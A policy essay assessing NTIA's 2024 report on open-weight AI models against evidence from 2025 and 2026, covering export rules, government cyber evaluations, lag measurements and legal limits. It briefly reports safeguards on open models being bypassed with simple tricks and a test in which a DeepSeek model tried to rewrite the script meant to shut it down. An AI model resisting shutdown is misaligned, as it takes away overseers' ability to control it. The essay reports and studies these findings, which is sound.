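The table also does not record which kind of model produced the result. If a closed model can help a hobbyist make a weapon, the government may still have time to keep that ability out of open models. If the evaluators first find that ability in an open model, people have already downloaded the weights, so the restriction can apply only to later releases.

### What the plan depended on

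The lag between closed and open models had to be long enough for the government to test a closed model, agree on what the results meant, choose a response and put it into force. NTIA did not say how long that would take. Commenters estimated the lag at about eight months to a year and a half, which would leave little time for a new regulation and even less for an act of Congress.

Closed models might also provide no lead time. A specialized open model such as the DNA model Evo need not follow a closed one with the same abilities, and audits of American companies would give no warning if a foreign developer published something new. NTIA recognized that closed models were not the only leading indicator, but it offered no other indicator as concrete.

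The plan also needed people the government did not have. NTIA acknowledged that the government could not yet track many of the risks from these models or deal with them effectively. It asked for technical specialists, social scientists, lawyers and policy analysts, and hoped to build on a hiring drive that the order had begun. The thresholds did not exist yet either, apart from the examples in the appendix. This was a serious gap, because a government that sets its threshold only after seeing a worrying result has to argue about the standard and the evidence at the same time, with less time left to act.

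NTIA's plan was better developed for detecting danger than for responding to it, because NTIA did not examine in detail whether the government had the legal power to do what the plan described. It named export control law and new legislation as possible bases for restrictions and left the constitutional questions to later analysis. Likewise, the government could compel the plan's audits only where an existing law allowed it.

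### How people received the report

Supporters of open models mostly welcomed the report, although some described it as more favorable to them than it was. In New America's *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), Prem Trivedi of its Open Technology Institute praised the focus on marginal risks and the call for rigorous evidence. Nick Garcia of Public Knowledge, a technology policy nonprofit, called the recommendation "an important policy landmark" and approved of building a flexible capacity to monitor and respond. He also said NTIA had found that many supposed reasons for restrictions lacked concrete evidence. This is accurate but incomplete, because NTIA also declined to rule out restrictions.

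Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy & Technology said in a statement carried by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, that there was "much clearer evidence" for the benefits of openness than for new risks. This was a stronger claim than NTIA had made. FedScoop's *Commerce report recommends government monitor open AI foundation model risks* more accurately described the report as inconclusive on whether restrictions were needed.

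NTIA's head, Alan Davidson, also stressed the benefits. *White House says no need to restrict open-source AI, for now* (O'Brien, 2024) quoted him as saying that a year earlier there had been "a strong narrative about risk", and that the report took "a more balanced view". In Axios' *NTIA head weighs in on the open source debate* (2024), he compared open models with open-source software, which people came to see as safer because many programmers could inspect it and find bugs. The comparison supports outside testing of models but applies less well to repairs. Programmers can usually write a bug fix that users want to install, but someone who wants to misuse a model has no reason to replace it with a safer version.

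Some supporters wanted NTIA to go further. *NTIA Affirms the Importance of Openness in AI* (2024), by Firefox maker Mozilla, welcomed the advice against restrictions, and Mozilla's policy director told MeriTalk that she hoped for more federal resources for open-source AI. *Doomsday Isn't Coming, But Politicization Might Be*, a post in the newsletter From the New World, was more critical. Its author liked much of the report but complained that NTIA had picked the middle of three options, as agencies tend to do, and had dismissed "full throated advocacy on behalf of open source". NTIA had argued against that third option because promoting openness could make many of the risks worse. "Dismissed" is also too strong, since NTIA supported subsidies.

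The same author praised the decision table as systematic, but asked whether, in its third row, restricting information was better than changing the supply chain. NTIA lists controls on materials in every column of that row except the one for a doctorate. The objection is stronger against the bottom row, where the government could tighten the licensing rules further before restricting any models.

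The Center for AI Policy, which had asked for firmer limits in its March comment, also wanted the government to get better at predicting when highly capable AI would arrive. NTIA's plan largely met that second request, but NTIA replied that the evidence did not yet justify firmer limits and that imposing them would make better evidence harder to get. That reply is reasonable for the models of 2024, but for a future model it is reasonable only if the monitoring takes place.

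In September, Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union argued in *NTIA’s Balanced Approach* (2024) that the plan was "more than 'wait and see'" because it called on the government to invest in staff and infrastructure. He said the government needed to do so soon.

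## What became of the recommendations after the order was revoked

NTIA's recommendations were not binding, and the order that had requested them was revoked less than six months after the report came out. In its last week, however, the Biden administration wrote one of NTIA's conclusions into a regulation. An export rule that the Commerce Department published on January 15, 2025, required a license to send the weights of the most advanced models abroad, with exceptions for companies based in allied countries. The rule covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, the same figure as in Order 14110, but exempted published weights, however powerful the model. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since restricting a model does little good when anyone can download an equally powerful one. Commerce reasoned that, for the time being, the benefits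 of open weights outweighed the risks, a conclusion NTIA had not been willing to draw.

Companies had until May 15 to comply with the rule. *The open weight paradox* reports that on May 13, the Commerce Department's export control bureau began to rescind it and told its officials not to enforce it.

### From revocation to the AI Action Plan

President Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, his first day in office. The revocation left the export rule in place because that rule rested on export control law. It ended the instruction to collect companies' reports under section 4.2, which was the part of NTIA's evidence gathering with the most legal force. Three days later, Trump signed Order 14179, which doesn't mention open weights. It required officials to review everything done under the old order and, within 180 days, to write an action plan.

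In its AI Action Plan, published on July 23, 2025, the White House praised open models because startups can use them without depending on a closed provider, and because businesses and governments can keep sensitive data to themselves. It also said the models have "geostrategic value" because they could become global standards. The plan leaves the decision to publish to the developer but calls for the government to create a supportive environment, for example by improving access to computing power. The White House also asked NTIA to bring interested parties together to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open models.

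Of the three options in the 2024 report, the plan is closest to promoting openness, which NTIA had rejected as its main policy. But the plan kept some monitoring by directing Commerce to test leading models for national security risks and to examine Chinese models for security flaws and censorship.

### Collecting evidence

That work fell to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as Commerce renamed the US AI Safety Institute in June 2025. That September, CAISI first evaluated models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and found that they lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In November, it judged Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, though still behind the leading American models.

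The 2026 evaluations are more detailed. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five fields, including two that the developer could not have trained on. The model came close to OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on competition mathematics (97% against 100% on one test) but was far behind on an unpublished software test (44% against 78%) and on hacking puzzles (an estimated 32% against 71%). It was about eight months behind the leading American models on CAISI's benchmarks, compared with about two months on the benchmarks DeepSeek had chosen.

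CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also tested safeguards. Z.ai, known in China as Zhipu, released the model's weights in June 2026, and CAISI ran them on its own cloud servers. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building working attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, although CAISI checked only whether the answers were compliant and detailed, not whether they were correct.

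CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its built-in refusals in place and called the safeguard results a lower bound, because anyone with the weights can remove those refusals. OpenAI had told NTIA in 2024 that tests of an open model should include the fine-tuning a malicious user would try, and the government's testing still falls short of that standard.

Timing is a bigger weakness. CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is dated three weeks after the weights came out. Kimi K3 was an exception, because CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights, but Commerce still had no power over a company in Beijing. Such tests can warn the people who defend computer networks, but they don't let the government stop a release.

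In 2026 the Trump administration set up a voluntary review of new frontier models, meaning the most capable ones. The review reportedly exempts US open-weight models, and the White House had no plans to publish the framework, according to *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026). NTIA had recommended almost the reverse, with criteria for testing open models before release and results made public as far as possible. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues against exempting them from requirements to reduce risk. The exemption matters little while American open models trail the best Chinese ones, but it would matter much more if the Action Plan succeeded and an American company took the lead.

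### Measuring the runway

NTIA's second step was to evaluate the evidence, especially the lag between closed and open models. CAISI now measures this lag with item response theory, a method from educational testing. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI fits all the abilities and difficulties together, plots the models by release date, and measures how far the Chinese trend lags the American one. On its scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, which means GPT-5.5's odds of solving any given task are more than ten times DeepSeek's.

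UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses a simpler method. For each open model, the institute finds a closed model that performs similarly and counts the months between their releases. It tested the models on 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, and on several cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for a model to attack. One range, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

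| Open-weight model | What was compared | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models of January to September 2025 | Cyber (UK AISI) | Various | 6 to 10 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
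| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Cyber ranges (UK AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

UK AISI treats the cyber ranges as weaker evidence because it has only a few of them. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance.

The 2026 figures range from four to eight months, while commenters in 2024 estimated eight months to a year and a half. The government took nine months just to consult the public and write the NTIA report, so a government that starts deliberating when a closed model comes out will probably finish too late. Testing closed models before release would give the government some extra time, which makes the voluntary review useful for open-weight policy even though it doesn't cover open models.

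### The 2024 judgements against the 2026 evidence

In 2024 NTIA could assume that American open models led those of other countries, and it worried that rivals would download them. By July 2026, China dominated the field, according to *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026). *China’s Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) suggests that the American bet on frontier models could be losing out to a cheaper, open alternative. This undermines the main tool NTIA had kept in reserve, a rule against publishing weights, because it would bind American developers, who no longer make the strongest open models, and leave the Chinese models online.

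NTIA's judgement that the added risk of cyberattacks was unclear is also outdated. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models. On a test of 41 real browser flaws, it never achieved the most serious result, running any code the attacker chooses on the target. The leading closed models achieved this on about 20 of the flaws.

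According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), Z.ai considered its next model, GLM-5.3, so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that in August it held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its controls. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, then found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had first done about five months earlier. Simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, but never past those of the Claude models they tested. The researchers work for Anthropic, which sells closed models, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. Tests by the security firm Irregular suggest that its abilities are still limited. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks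 in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model.

These comparisons come close to measuring marginal risk as NTIA defined it. GLM-5.3 gives an attacker much of the ability of the leading closed models without the controls that those models' developers impose.

The measured lag of four to eight months roughly fits this case. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that UK AISI had seen since it began testing, which prompted international warnings. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 four months later, in August. UK AISI had cautioned that its figures couldn't predict whether open models would repeat those jumps, but GLM-5.3 is a reason to think they can.

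The evidence on CBRN weapons is thinner. NTIA wrote in 2024 that no model offered help beyond what people could find on the internet. In August 2025 OpenAI decided to treat GPT-5 as highly capable in biology and chemistry, as a precaution and without definitive proof that it could help a novice cause severe harm. CAISI later found DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, about as capable as GPT-5 overall, but none of CAISI's nine benchmarks measured how useful a model is for making a weapon. Still, NTIA's statement is no longer safe to rely on, and a government following NTIA's plan would by now have tested open models for this ability.

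NTIA had also set aside the danger that a model might evade human control as too speculative to discuss in depth. In a test by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organization, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite the script meant to shut it down. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) reports that it did this 12% of the time with the provider's filters on and 40% of the time without them. People who run the weights on their own computer don't have those filters unless they add their own.

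### Acting on the evidence

The toughest federal measure so far applied to closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to export its Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how Anthropic, which had no way to check every user's nationality, switched the models off for all its customers. The episode shows that the government can act quickly, but also that a license requirement for foreign users can cut off everyone when a company serves the whole world from one website.

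There have been proposals on open-weight models but apparently no restrictions as of early December 2026. Some officials suggested over the summer that export controls and other limits on Chinese open models were coming. On November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House select committee on China published a joint report after a seven-month investigation. They had obtained documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. They found that Chinese open models were already widely used across the American economy, though much of that use was hard to track, and that no American open model could compete on price and performance. Their nonbinding recommendations fall under headings such as "Build the American Alternative" and "Know What Is Running".

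The committees compared the problem with Huawei's telecom equipment, which Congress paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison works for dependence on a cheap supplier but less well for control, because Huawei kept supplying and servicing its equipment, whereas a company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever the Chinese developer does. The committees themselves noted a second difficulty, that a model can be renamed and built into other products until nobody knows where it came from.

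Some of the restraint NTIA had in mind now comes from China. On December 3, DeepSeek published a policy under which a model approved for its website needs separate approval before the company releases the weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest open model available and with the leading closed ones. This is close to NTIA's marginal-risk test, although DeepSeek evaluates its own models. Beijing may go further. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026), China's Commerce Ministry has discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on overseas access to advanced models, including a ban on public release. The center's October commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* describes draft Chinese export controls as a possible shift away from the country's long-standing support for open weights. If Beijing imposes such restrictions, they could slow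 the spread of Chinese models more than anything Washington has done, and American businesses that rely on those models would need replacements.

### The dispute over restrictions

On July 24, 2026, amid the talk of new limits, 25 companies and organizations signed Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). They included Meta, Microsoft, Palantir, Mozilla and Hugging Face, but not OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. The signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". They argued that customers should be able to keep their data and change suppliers, and that relying on a few closed models would create single points of failure. They acknowledged that developers can't control weights after releasing them, but said defenders need models as capable as those attackers use.

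That reply is only partly convincing. Open models do help defenders, and Fasano and colleagues acknowledged this about GLM-5.3. But defenders can also use closed models. Anthropic gave trusted defenders early access to Mythos Preview, and they used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities. Defenders most need time to fix the flaws before attackers have the same tools, but publishing weights gives both sides access on the same day.

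The letter's competitive argument is stronger, at least against rules that apply only to American developers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that such rules would favor closed systems at home and cede leadership in open models to other countries. An essay in Just Security adds that most governments, universities and startups will never build a frontier model and will use open ones, so if the United States shuts down its own, they will choose Chinese ones. Meta made much the same prediction to NTIA in 2024. It now fairly describes the market, although Chinese developers took the lead without the United States restricting its own open models.

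An article excerpted by CNAS (2026) in August supports limits, citing CAISI's finding that one DeepSeek model complied with every request for help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models refused nearly all of them. It also objects to the Chinese military's use of Chinese models, which it says are displacing American open-source developers. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) takes a third position, that the degree of openness should depend on a risk assessment of each model.

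The two sides also disagree about distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The House committees wrote that the developers had used fraudulent accounts and networks of proxies to collect the outputs, and that much of China's apparent progress depended on distillation. The July letter had described distillation as a widely used technique and called for targeted measures against unlawful copying only.

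The dispute bears on whether American companies can lengthen the runway, which NTIA had treated as something to measure. If distillation explains much of the Chinese progress, they could lengthen it by detecting fraudulent accounts, without any rule on publishing weights. If distillation explains little, restrictions aimed at it would burden ordinary developers and barely change the runway.

### Legal authority

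NTIA had named export control law as one possible basis for restrictions, but US export rules generally don't cover published technology. To control a model's open weights, Commerce would have to change those rules before the weights were released. Khawam argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Another Just Security article objects that licensing would force developers to check the identity of everyone who wants a model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse inside the United States.

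The First Amendment is another obstacle. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about encryption exports, a federal appeals court held that computer source code is protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court agreed that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did. Weights look closer to the second case, because people can read source code to learn how a program works, while billions of weights mean little to a reader until a computer runs them. Researchers who study weights would dispute this, and no court appears to have settled the question.

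Restrictions on Chinese weights would raise different questions, because developers in China can't claim First Amendment rights for what they publish from there. But Americans have a right to receive material from abroad, which the Supreme Court recognized in 1965 in a case about communist publications sent by mail. The emergency powers law behind most US sanctions also exempts "informational materials", and two federal judges relied on that exemption in 2020 when they blocked Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok. Congress later passed a law against the app, which the Supreme Court upheld in January 2025. A limit on Chinese models would probably be safer in court if Congress passed it.
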